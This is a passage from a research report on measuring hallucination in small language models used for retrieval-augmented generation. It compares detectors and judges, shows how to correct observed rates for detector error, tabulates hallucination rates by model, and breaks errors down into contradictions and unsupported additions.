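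Judges can also wrongly flag many answers that contain no hallucinations. When Niu and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on RAGTruth's question answering, it flagged 90.6 percent of the hallucinated answers, but only a third of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Mulakkayala and colleagues found the same problem in three newer open models, which they gave a single prompt and compared with RAGTruth's labels. Qwen-2.5-32B passed only 25.6 percent of the answers that annotators had marked as clean, Llama-3.1-70B 21.6 percent and Gemma-2-27B 2.3 percent.

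Those figures apply only to answers that another detector had already flagged, because Mulakkayala and colleagues tested no others. The 176 clean answers were therefore the ones most likely to look suspicious, and some may contain errors that the annotators missed. All three judges date from 2024, and newer models may do better. The judges agreed on how four versions of the answers ranked, but not on how much they differed. Unedited answers had the most hallucinations, followed by answers with rewritten claims, answers with claims replaced by source text, and answers with the suspect claims deleted. The estimated benefit of deletion was 39 percentage points with Qwen as the judge and 4 with Gemma.

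#### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues designed FaithJudge to guide a judge better by showing it other models' human-annotated responses to the same source before it assesses a new one. The annotations show which words were wrong, which part of the source was relevant and how serious the annotators considered the error. If they marked a particular date as unsupported, for example, the judge can recognise the same mistake in the new response.

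The researchers tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, which has ten annotated summaries of each article, by showing the judge nine and asking it about the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones, giving a sensitivity of 81 percent, a specificity of 87 percent and a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent. These figures exclude summaries labelled benign or questionable. Counting those as hallucinated lowered balanced accuracy to 77.6 percent.

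On RAGTruth's question answering, FaithJudge reached 85.4 percent, compared with 81.6 percent for the same judge without annotated examples. To get this improvement, people must first annotate several responses to every source, which is practical for a leaderboard with a fixed set of documents but useless for checking an answer to a question that a user has just asked.

#### Token-level detectors

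A token-level detector identifies which words in an answer are hallucinated. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) built one from ModernBERT, a model that reads text but does not generate it. The detector takes the passages, question and answer as one sequence and gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 are grouped into a flagged span. If any part of the answer is flagged, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

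The larger version of Kovács and Recski's detector has 396 million parameters, and they report speeds of 30 to 60 answers a second on a single graphics processor. After training on RAGTruth, it reached an F1 score of 79.2 percent for classifying whole responses across the three tasks. For question answering alone, F1 was 70.2 percent, precision 65.9 percent and recall 75.0 percent. These percentages are consistent with 160 hallucinated answers among the 900 in the question-answering test. The detector would then have caught 120 of the 160 and wrongly flagged 62 of the 740 clean answers, a specificity of about 92 percent. It was less accurate at locating errors, with an F1 of 58.9 percent across all tasks for the overlap between predicted and human-marked spans.

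CORTEX detects hallucinated tokens from the internal state of a language model. Furumai and colleagues run the same answer through an open model twice, with and without the retrieved documents, and compare the model's representations of each token. They expect the representation to change more, and more coherently, for a token supported by the documents than for a hallucinated one. They train a small classifier on labelled tokens to tell the two apart. The open model need not be the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works on answers from models available only through a remote service.

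#### HalluGuard

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained *HalluGuard*, a checker with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run alongside a small answering model. The checker takes a document and one claim, writes out its reasoning, labels the claim as grounded or hallucinated, and justifies the label by citing the document.

The researchers started with about 86,000 web documents. A 70-billion-parameter model rewrote them in varied styles and produced one claim for each, half of them grounded and half hallucinated. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model then each assessed every claim, giving a pair of responses. The researchers treated the larger model's response as the better one, and kept the pair only if that response had the right label and two other models preferred it. They trained the checker, a version of Qwen3-4B, on the remaining 75,360 pairs.

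HalluGuard's balanced accuracy was 84.0 percent on claims from RAGTruth and 75.7 percent on average across the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against documents. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version also scored 84.0 percent on the RAGTruth claims. Qwen3-4B, the model HalluGuard was built on, scored 83.7 percent on them with the same prompt before the additional training, so most of HalluGuard's ability on these claims came from the base model. Turning off HalluGuard's written reasoning lowered its RAGTruth score by 21.8 points, a much larger effect than that of the additional training.

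The table gives balanced accuracy on data from RAGTruth. The figure for LettuceDetect follows from the counts above.

| Detector | What it judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summaries | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck, 7B | Whole summaries | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Whole summaries | 85.1% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | Whole answers to questions, selected sources | 85.4% |
| LettuceDetect, large | Whole answers to questions | About 83% |
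| MiniCheck, 7B | Claims | 84.0% |
| HalluGuard, 4B | Claims | 84.0% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks and units differ. LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth, so its accuracy on unfamiliar documents may be lower. A published score may come from one lucky training run. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter detector five times, changing only the random starting conditions. Four versions had F1 scores between 77.5 and 79.6 percent, and one produced no usable results.

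HalluGuard and LettuceDetect do not separate contradictions from unsupported additions, so neither can produce a breakdown of errors by type without further work. Niu and colleagues found that their detector caught evident errors more reliably than subtle ones, so a breakdown based on it would underrepresent subtle errors.

### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

Whether a detector with a balanced accuracy of 84 percent is good enough to measure a hallucination rate depends on how common hallucinations are.

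Let p be the true share of hallucinated answers. The detector flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags some of the clean answers, in a proportion equal to 1 − specificity. The observed rate is the sum of the two groups:

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

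Epidemiologists use the same correction when a screening test misclassifies some patients. The correction works only if the detector is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

A detector with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, close to LettuceDetect's figures for question answering, catches 75 percent of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If it flags 30 percent of all answers, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or about 31 percent. The two rates are close because the missed hallucinations and the false alarms almost cancel out. If it flags 12 percent, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or about 3 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 31 would be hallucinated, and the detector would catch 23 of them. It would also flag 97 of the 969 clean answers, so about four in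 five of its 120 flags would be false alarms. A model that never hallucinated would still have an observed rate of 10 percent.

HalluGuard's results on RAGTruth show the effect in real data. Bergeron and colleagues report that 1,266 of 16,311 claims, or 7.8 percent, were hallucinated. HalluGuard caught 984 of these but also flagged 1,396 grounded claims. Counting all 2,380 flagged claims as hallucinations would give a rate of 14.6 percent, nearly twice the true figure. Given HalluGuard's sensitivity of 77.7 percent and specificity of 90.7 percent, the formula corrects this to 7.8 percent. The match is guaranteed here because the sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same claims. A developer who applies the formula to new data has to assume that they still hold.

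Mulakkayala and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that the source supported each claim, and flagged any claim below 50 percent. That rule flagged half of the claims in answers to questions but only a third of those in news summaries. The model's median estimate of support was 0.56 for question answering and 0.97 for summaries, so the same cut-off affected the two kinds of text very differently. The model ranked claims well from most to least suspicious, but it flagged too many. Of the claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, it flagged 37 percent, while only 17 percent contained hallucinated text.

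Small errors in measured specificity distort the estimated hallucination rate most when the observed rate is low. In the example with 12 percent flagged, a specificity of 0.88 would put the true rate at zero, and one of 0.92 would put it at 6 percent. With 30 percent flagged, the same change moves the true rate only from 29 to 33 percent. Measuring specificity to within two percentage points requires many hallucination-free answers. FaithJudge's 87 percent was measured on only 203 summaries, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 91 percent.

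### Rankings of models with low rates

Models write differently, and a detector may make more mistakes on one style than on another, so it could rank the models incorrectly. If it made mistakes at the same rate for every model, its rankings would still be right on average, and correcting for the mistakes would change only the size of the gaps between models.

Suppose one model hallucinates in 3 percent of its answers but paraphrases freely, and the detector's specificity for its answers is 0.88. A second model hallucinates in 6 percent but stays close to the wording of the passages, which raises specificity to 0.93. With a sensitivity of 0.75 for both, the detector flags about 14 percent of the first model's answers and 11 percent of the second's, so the second model appears to hallucinate less often even though its true rate is twice as high.

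Tamber and colleagues found signs that FaithJudge treats models unevenly. It tended to miss hallucinations, most clearly those from the Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models. They also compared rankings of the ten models in FaithBench with a ranking from human annotations that included benign and questionable cases. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human ranking, and the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently.

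The choice of judge can change the measured hallucination rate even when it leaves most of the ranking intact. In another test, Tamber and colleagues had three judges assess responses to 511 sources. The judges counted 31, 52 and 71 hallucinated responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 6, 10 and 14 percent. All three ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models tested, but they disagreed on which was best. Gemini, acting as judge, ranked o3-mini above itself, counting 29 hallucinated responses from o3-mini and 31 of its own, a difference too small to be meaningful.

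When Vectara's current leaderboard launched, its lowest hallucination rate was 3.3 percent. The true rate can't be calculated without knowing the commercial detector's sensitivity and specificity. If its sensitivity were 0.50, the true rate would be 0.6 percent with a specificity of 0.97 and 4.7 percent with a specificity of 0.99. A larger test set reduces random variation but not the detector's bias. Small test sets have this bias and more random variation too. Even if a perfect judge found 7 hallucinations in the 139 question-answering responses on Tamber and colleagues' leaderboard, a rate of 5 percent, the model's long-run rate could plausibly be between 2.5 and 10 percent.

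Automatic detectors can therefore distinguish a model that hallucinates in 40 percent of its answers from one that does so in 15 percent, but they cannot reliably rank models whose true rates are all within a few points of 3 percent. To rank those models, people have to read the flagged answers to remove false alarms, and a sample of the unflagged ones to find what the detector missed. Checking the unflagged answers takes more work. In the example with 1,000 answers and 120 flags, only about 8 of the remaining 880 answers would be hallucinated, so a random sample of 100 would contain, on average, fewer than one.

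## How often do small models hallucinate when the documents are relevant?

The most reliable counts of hallucination in small models come from people reading every answer, but they are also among the oldest. Niu and colleagues made theirs for RAGTruth, using models from 2023. Each question came with three passages from a search engine, so most passages were probably on topic, though some may not have contained the whole answer.

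Llama-2-7B-chat hallucinated in 510 of its 989 answers (52 percent) and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 378 (38 percent). The larger versions of Llama 2 hallucinated less often than the 7B version, in 399 answers (40 percent) at 13 billion parameters and 320 (32 percent) at 70 billion. GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in 75 answers (8 percent) and GPT-4 in 48 (5 percent).

In the Llama 2 family, increasing the parameter count tenfold therefore cut the share of faulty answers by a little over a third. The larger models also wrote shorter answers, but the number of hallucinated spans per hundred words still fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.40.

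Larger models did not hallucinate less on every task. When describing businesses from structured records, the 13-billion-parameter Llama hallucinated in 95 percent of its texts and the 7-billion-parameter one in 86 percent. Mistral hallucinated less often than Llama-2-7B when answering questions but more often when summarizing news (65 percent of cases versus 46 percent).

Longer passages did not lead to more hallucination in question answering. Niu and colleagues sorted the questions into three groups by passage length, and each group averaged about 0.5 hallucinated spans per answer. But the longest passages were only 400 words. In news summarisation, where some articles ran to 1,400 words, the average rose from 0.29 spans in the group with the shortest articles to 0.44 in the group with the longest. A RAG system that sends several thousand words with each question could therefore hallucinate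 more than RAGTruth suggests.

### The effect of the prompt template

The same two small models have lower hallucination rates when the rate is measured over sentences rather than whole answers. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, found hallucinations in about 21 percent of the sentences that Llama-2-7B-chat wrote and about 10 percent of those from Mistral-7B-Instruct. If every answer had three sentences and the errors fell at random, about half of Llama's answers would contain an error, which is compatible with RAGTruth's 52 percent.

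Ridder and Schilling took their facts from Wikipedia articles newer than 22 February 2024, which neither model could have seen in training. They asked each question twice, once with the passage that contained the answer and once with unrelated text. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in the models' answers, and its labels matched human labels on 98 percent of a sample of 274. Because half of the prompts did not contain the answer, the hallucination rates cover both relevant and irrelevant documents.

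The dataset is more useful for comparing prompt templates, the fixed wording into which software inserts the passages and the question. With one template, Llama-2-7B-chat hallucinated in about 16 percent of its sentences. With another, from the public library of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, the rate was between 32 and 40 percent. Ridder and Schilling assigned the templates at random, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference. The difference is proportionally larger than the one between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 in RAGTruth. Some of it may come from the prompts with unrelated text, if one template more often got the model to decline to answer.

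Compressing the model mattered much less than the wording of the prompt. Llama-2-7B-chat's hallucination rate stayed close to 21 percent in all the 8-bit and 4-bit versions that Ridder and Schilling ran. So it makes sense for a developer who has compressed a model to fit a laptop to check the prompt's wording before the compression.

### One model, different rates

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, hallucinated in 5 to 48 percent of its answers or summaries across several recent tests. The rate was even higher on some tasks and groups of questions within those tests.

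It hallucinates far less than its predecessor on questions from RAGTruth. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, Tamber and colleagues counted hallucinations in 17 of its 139 answers, or 12 percent, whereas people had found them in 52 percent of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to the full set. The switch from human judges to FaithJudge could account for some of that fall. GPT-3.5-turbo offers a rough check because both judged its answers. People found errors in 8 percent of them and FaithJudge in 6 percent, even though the leaderboard had dropped the easiest sources. FaithJudge's tendency to miss errors is therefore unlikely to explain a drop from 52 to 12 percent.

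A second test produced a similar rate. *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, tested three small models on 1,200 questions from HaluBench, a benchmark with six sources, including RAGTruth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results. On the 200 RAGTruth questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 10 or 14 percent of the answers it attempted, depending on the search method.

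The other five sources reported much higher rates. Over all of HaluBench, with the better of two search methods, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 29 percent of the questions and hallucinated in 44 percent of the answers it gave. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a passage, it hallucinated in 69 percent of its answers. Poor search results cannot explain most of these hallucinations, because each question has one relevant document and the search scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 means this document always came first.

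Mala and colleagues' labelling method probably explains some of it. Their judge had to label each response correct, hallucinated or a refusal, so there was no label for an answer that used the right passage but got a calculation wrong. The judge occasionally returned another label, such as "Incorrect", and the researchers discarded those cases. Two experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge about 95 percent of the time, but they were approving or rejecting its labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

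Legal questions gave some of the highest hallucination rates per answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight systems that paired two search methods with four language models. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. On 149 questions about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 30 percent of its answers with BM25, which matches words, and 48 percent with E5, an embedding model. On 168 questions in French about a national civil code, its rate was higher with BM25 (46 percent) than with E5 (32 percent).

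Many of the faulty answers were mostly sound. Of the 72 faulty answers Llama gave to GDPR questions with E5, 38 contained only one hallucinated claim. Across the four combinations of search method and law, Llama hallucinated between 4.6 and 17.9 percent of its claims. The best system, GPT-5 with BM25, hallucinated 1.5 percent of its claims on the GDPR and 1.2 percent on the civil code, but 20 percent of its GDPR answers and 8 percent of its civil code answers contained an error. The GDPR answers averaged 18 claims each, which is why so many contained an error despite the low rate per claim.

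The search method sometimes mattered more than the model. GPT-5 with E5 hallucinated in 36 percent of its GDPR answers, more than Llama 3.1 8B with BM25. On 35 civil-code questions representing ordinary citizens' needs, Llama hallucinated in 80 percent of its answers with BM25 and 23 percent with E5. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference must have come from the passages. Das and colleagues did not report separate rates for answers based on relevant passages, which would probably be lower.

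They then repeated the test with 142 questions drafted by a legal expert. Llama's rate stayed high, at 25 to 42 percent of answers. The claim rate of GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 1.5 to 7.2 percent on the GDPR and from 1.2 to 11.8 percent on the civil code. GPT-4 with E5 was now the most reliable system, with errors in 4 percent of its GDPR answers and 8.5 percent of its civil code answers.

Twenty-six of the expert's GDPR questions contained a false premise, and Llama with BM25 hallucinated in 14 of its answers to them. A false-premise question from the original set asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. Even with relevant passages, the model has to notice that they do not support the question's premise.

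Some of the legal results are inconsistent, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the large differences between systems. Das and colleagues count every contradicted claim as a hallucination, so the share of answers with at least one contradicted claim should never exceed the overall hallucination rate. In their reported figures, it does for several systems. For GPT-4 with BM25 on the civil code, the share is 20.8 percent, while the overall rate is 15.5 percent.

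### Smaller and newer models

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it rarely answers. In the tests by Mala and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B had the lowest rate on HaluBench, 8 percent of all questions, because it refused 87 percent of them. It hallucinated in 59 percent of the answers it gave. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, it answered only nine of the 1,200 questions when the search used a simple embedding method, and hallucinated in five of those answers. The prompt had told the models to decline if the passages were insufficient, but Gemma declined far too often.

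Refusals also explain why a better search method can appear to make a model less faithful. Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, hallucinated on 9 percent of the HotpotQA questions with the simple search, and on 16 percent when Mala and colleagues combined word matching with embeddings and reranked the results. But refusals fell from 53 to 35 percent and correct answers rose from 38 to 49 percent, so most of the additional answers were right. Even the better search often missed one or both of the necessary documents, so the HotpotQA rates reflect missing evidence as much as misuse of what was retrieved.

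The broadest recent comparison of small models, *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same 500 questions in Russian. The models received the reference documents directly, so search errors could not affect the results, but the documents did not answer every question. Three LLM judges scored each answer for faithfulness from 0 to 1.

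Llama-2-7B-chat had the lowest average, 0.42. Qwen3-8B had the highest of the small models, 0.83. GPT-5-mini, a larger model included for comparison, averaged 0.89. Qwen3-1.7B, with a quarter as many parameters as Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged 0.74.

Larger models scored higher within each generation of Qwen, but the gains shrank as size increased. Qwen2.5 scored 0.63 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.72 at 3 billion and 0.77 at 7 billion, while Qwen3 scored 0.74 at 1.7 billion, 0.81 at 4 billion and 0.83 at 8 billion. Without a graphics processor, Qwen3-8B took an average of 339 seconds per answer, compared with 71 seconds for a later version of Qwen3-4B that scored 0.80. Baturova and colleagues chose this later version for their product.

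A model's family and generation made a bigger difference than its size. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored from 0.42 to 0.83, a range about three times as wide as the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.67, below the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

These scores are not hallucination rates, because an average of 0.83 could mean that the judges gave 17 percent of the answers a zero or that they marked nearly every answer down slightly. Two of the three judges, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, were also being scored, and they came first and second for faithfulness. Baturova and colleagues tested the judges on answers swapped in from other questions, which are much easier to spot than one wrong date in an otherwise accurate answer. The models' weak Russian may also have lowered some scores, especially for the older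 models, so the ranking might be different in English.

### Leaderboards and summarisation

The lowest published rates for small models come from summarisation rather than question answering. On Vectara's older leaderboard, which used its HHEM detector, Qwen3-4B hallucinated in 2.7 percent of summaries and Qwen2.5-7B in 2.8 percent. A copy of the leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Gemma 3 1B at 5.3 percent, Llama 3.1 8B at 5.4 percent and IBM's Granite 3.0 8B at 6.5 percent.

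Larger models had no consistent advantage there. Qwen3's hallucination rate was 2.7 percent at 4 billion parameters, 2.2 percent at 14 billion and 2.8 percent at 32 billion. Llama-2-70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had rates of 5.9 and 6.6 percent, both worse than Gemma 3 1B. Most of these differences are smaller than the detector's likely error. The task was also easy, since half of the articles had about 217 words or fewer.

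Vectara replaced that leaderboard with one based on longer and harder articles because the top scores had become too close together. At launch, the lowest rate on the new leaderboard was the 3.3 percent mentioned earlier, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Strong reasoning evidently does not guarantee a faithful summary. Vectara also ranks small models separately, but its limit for "small" is 32 billion parameters, four times the limit used in this report.

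FaithJudge covers both kinds of task, and the effect of model size varies between them. On RAGTruth questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 12 percent of its answers and the later Llama 3.3 70B in 4 percent. On descriptions of businesses, the rates were 51 and 22 percent. On FaithBench's deliberately difficult articles, each model hallucinated in 32 of 72 summaries. A developer who chose the larger model for its results on questions might see no improvement when summarising difficult articles.

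Overall FaithJudge hallucination rates do not consistently fall as model size increases across families either. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, hallucinated in 17.0 percent of its responses. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives a rate of 20.7 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, a model about five times as large.

### What the figures show about size

The table gathers the main results for small models. Rates are comparable only where the task, unit, judge and source all match.

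| Model | Size | Released | Task | Unit | Judge | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 7B | 2023 | Everyday questions | Answers | People | 52% | Niu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7B | 2023 | Everyday questions | Answers | People | 38% | Niu and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 7B | 2023 | Wikipedia questions, half without the answer | Sentences | GPT-4o | About 21% | Ridder and Schilling |
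| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7B | 2023 | Wikipedia questions, half without the answer | Sentences | GPT-4o | About 10% | Ridder and Schilling |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 2024 | Everyday questions, easiest removed | Answers | o3-mini with annotated examples | 12% | Tamber and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 2024 | Legal questions | Answers | Automatic claim labels | 30–48% | Das and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 2024 | Legal questions | Claims | Automatic claim labels | 4.6–17.9% | Das and colleagues |
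| Gemma 2 2B | 2B | 2024 | HaluBench questions | Attempted answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | Mala and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 2025 | HaluBench questions | Attempted answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | Mala and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 2024 | HaluBench questions | Attempted answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | Mala and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 2025 | Russian questions | Mean score, 0 to 1 | Three LLM judges | 0.74 | Baturova and colleagues |
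| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 2025 | Russian questions | Mean score, 0 to 1 | Three LLM judges | 0.67 | Baturova and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 2025 | Russian questions | Mean score, 0 to 1 | Three LLM judges | 0.83 | Baturova and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 2025 | Summarisation | Summaries | HHEM | 5.3% | Ecosyste.ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 2025 | Summarisation | Summaries | HHEM | 2.7% | Vectara |
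| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 2024 | Summarisation | Summaries | HHEM | 5.4% | Ecosyste.ms |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 8B | 2024 | Summarisation | Summaries | HHEM | 6.5% | Ecosyste.ms |

In question answering, larger models usually hallucinate less than smaller ones from the same family and generation, as with Llama 2 and both generations of Qwen. But a newer small model can hallucinate less than an older large one. On RAGTruth questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a hallucination rate of 12 percent, compared with 32 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a year earlier.

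None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. Developers change training data and methods between generations, so a 2025 model differs from a 2023 one in much more than its parameter count. Even within a generation, developers may train a small model on a larger one's output, which Baturova and colleagues mention in connection with the smaller Qwen models. If the small Qwen models were trained this way, some of their faithfulness may come from the larger model, and a model of the same size trained without a larger model's output could do worse.

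Prompts and answer lengths vary as well. Baturova and colleagues used one prompt for every model, which could favour the models it happens to suit. Given how much the template changed Llama-2-7B-chat's rate, a different prompt could reorder models with close scores. In the legal tests with BM25, GPT-5 averaged 18 claims per GDPR answer and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 11, so counting faulty answers made the small model look closer to GPT-5 than counting faulty claims did.

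The RAGTruth questions are the closest comparison for a developer whose documents are short, relevant and in English. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 10 to 14 percent of its answers to them across two tests with different judges. Qwen3-4B, which is half the size and a year newer, hallucinated in 8 or 9 percent of the answers it attempted in the tests by Mala and colleagues, and refused only about 6 percent of the questions. The same model hallucinated in 71 percent of its attempts on DROP with the better search, so a developer estimating an error rate should give the kind of question at least as much weight as the size of the model.

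## Which kinds of error are most common?

When models answer questions from retrieved passages, most of the text that people mark as hallucinated adds unsupported information rather than contradicting the passages. Niu and colleagues found more additions than contradictions in RAGTruth, especially in question answering, and evident cases made up a large part of both kinds. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) counted the hallucinated characters of each type and measured their detector's recall for each.

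| Type | Share in answers | Recall in answers | Share in news summaries | Recall in news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evident contradiction | 7.5% | 14.0% | 32.3% | 16.6% |
| Subtle contradiction | 0% | None to catch | 1.9% | 18.3% |
| Evident addition | 74.8% | 87.6% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Subtle addition | 17.7% | 91.2% | 5.7% | 37.7% |

Additions account for about 92 percent of the hallucinated text in answers and 66 percent in summaries. The difference in task probably explains much of the gap. A summary consists almost entirely of restated facts, each of which the model can get wrong, while a model answering a question about daily life may add advice that isn't in the passages.

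### What the RAGTruth figures cover

Yamada and Arase counted 31,335 hallucinated characters in answers. They do not say beside the counts which data split they used, but only the test split fits. It has 900 answers, and 5.4 percent of their text is hallucinated. Combined with the character count, this implies about 645 characters per answer, which is plausible given RAGTruth's average of 119 words. The same calculation for their training data gives only 88 characters per answer.

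About 18 percent of answers in the test split contain a hallucination, compared with 29 percent across all of RAGTruth, so the full dataset could have a somewhat different mix of errors. The counts also combine all six models. In RAGTruth as a whole, the two small models produced 55 percent of the hallucinated spans in question answering and the two GPT models produced 5 percent, so the combined mix mostly reflects Llama 2 and Mistral as they were in 2023.

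Counting characters gives additions more weight because an invented sentence is longer than a wrong number. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) counts responses instead, using 1,959 RAGTruth responses from each of three models. Additions appeared in 43 to 47 percent of them and contradictions in 31 to 36 percent, a ratio of about 1.3 or 1.4 to 1. When an error must make up at least 10 percent (presumably of the response's text) to count, the ratio rises to between 1.8 and 2.5 to 1, since contradictions more often take up only a few words. RAGTruth has only 989 questions, so the responses must come from more than one task, and the ratios do not describe question answering alone.

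In question answering, the difference in length between additions and contradictions is unlikely to change which kind is more common. If the average addition were three times as long as the average contradiction, contradictions would make up about 20 percent of the errors instead of 7.5 percent. The two kinds would be equally common only if additions were 12 times as long. In summaries, they would be equally common if additions were only about twice as long, so additions may lead there entirely because of their length.

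Some of the additions may also be true. Niu and colleagues labeled 846 of the 2,927 hallucinated spans in question answering, or 29 percent, as "implicit_true". If those spans make up the same share of the hallucinated text, then for a developer who accepts true additions, the share of contradictions would rise from 7.5 to about 10.5 percent, still far below the share of additions.

### How detectors distort the mix

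A developer who cannot pay annotators has to estimate the mix of error types with a detector, which may miss one type far more often than another. Yamada and Arase's detector is an extreme case. It hides one token of the answer at a time and searches the source for the token that best fits the gap. If the best match scores below 0.68, the detector marks the hidden token as hallucinated.

The detector works well for invented content, which often has no counterpart in the source, but less well for contradictions, which usually have a close one. In one example, the source said that a pharmacists' association opposed laws requiring or prohibiting pharmacists' participation in executions, but the model wrote that the association had "urged" laws prohibiting it. The detector missed the error because it matched "urged" to the source with a score of 0.787, probably because the surrounding words were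 so similar. One of the researchers checked a sample of words by hand and found that the detector had misjudged 32 of 41 contradictory words but only 12 of 71 unsupported ones.

The effect on an error profile follows from the two recalls. Let p be the true share of contradictions in the hallucinated text. Leaving false alarms aside, the share that the detector reports is:

reported share = (recall for contradictions × p) / (recall for contradictions × p + recall for additions × (1 − p))

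In question answering, the detector's recall is 0.14 for contradictions and about 0.88 for the two kinds of addition together, so it underreports the share of hallucinated text that is contradictory. A true share of 7.5 percent would appear as 1.3 percent, and a true share of 50 percent would appear as 14 percent. In summaries, where the detector also misses many additions, the true share of 34 percent would appear as 15 percent.

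False alarms make this worse, because only 40.9 percent of the characters the detector flagged in answers were hallucinated. A developer who assumed that all the other flagged text was unsupported would estimate the share of contradictions at about half a percent, and might conclude that the model hardly ever misstates its documents.

Other detectors miss different types of error. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) describes one that uses a language model's attention patterns, which record how much weight each token gives to the others. When it checked descriptions of businesses, it caught evident contradictions much more reliably than additions, so a profile based on it would exaggerate the share of contradictions for that task. The right correction therefore depends on both the detector and the task, and a developer needs the detector's recall for each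 type of error, measured on text similar to their own.

LLM judges can also recognise an error but give it the wrong type. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations about Korean finance with inserted errors of known types. GPT-5 correctly identified 110 of 158 contradictions. It labelled 24 of the others as containing no hallucination and 20 as unsupported additions. It labelled only 4 of 78 unsupported additions as contradictions. Including false alarms, GPT-5 counted 126 contradictions instead of 158, and 87 unsupported additions instead of 78.

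Small models were much worse than GPT-5 at identifying the type of error. Across the benchmark's five types, the average F1 score was 0.72 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Qwen3-8B and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. The inserted errors were deliberately subtle and the text was Korean, so the scores might be higher on ordinary English answers.

### Errors that the first annotators missed

The human labels in RAGTruth are incomplete too. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled RAGTruth's test split, using 2,675 responses from all three tasks. A language model compared each response with its source and flagged the 1,546 (58 percent) where its judgment differed from the original annotation. Two authors then independently reviewed every flagged response and discussed their disagreements, which left fewer than 0.5 percent in dispute.

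The review added 3,540 hallucinated spans, bringing the total to about 3.1 times the original number. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 responses. The share of responses with at least one hallucination rose from a little over a third to about 60 percent. Yu and colleagues sorted the added spans into four main patterns.

| Pattern | Share of added spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% | The source says only that Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria. The model calls it a "common route". |
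| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 25.4% | The source says that 100 people fell ill: 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model writes "100 passengers and 5 crew". |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | The source says that a fraternity would need to establish damages in order to sue. The model says that it cannot show financial harm. |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% | The source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe". The model writes "John Doe", the usual placeholder name. |
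| Other | 10.3% | |

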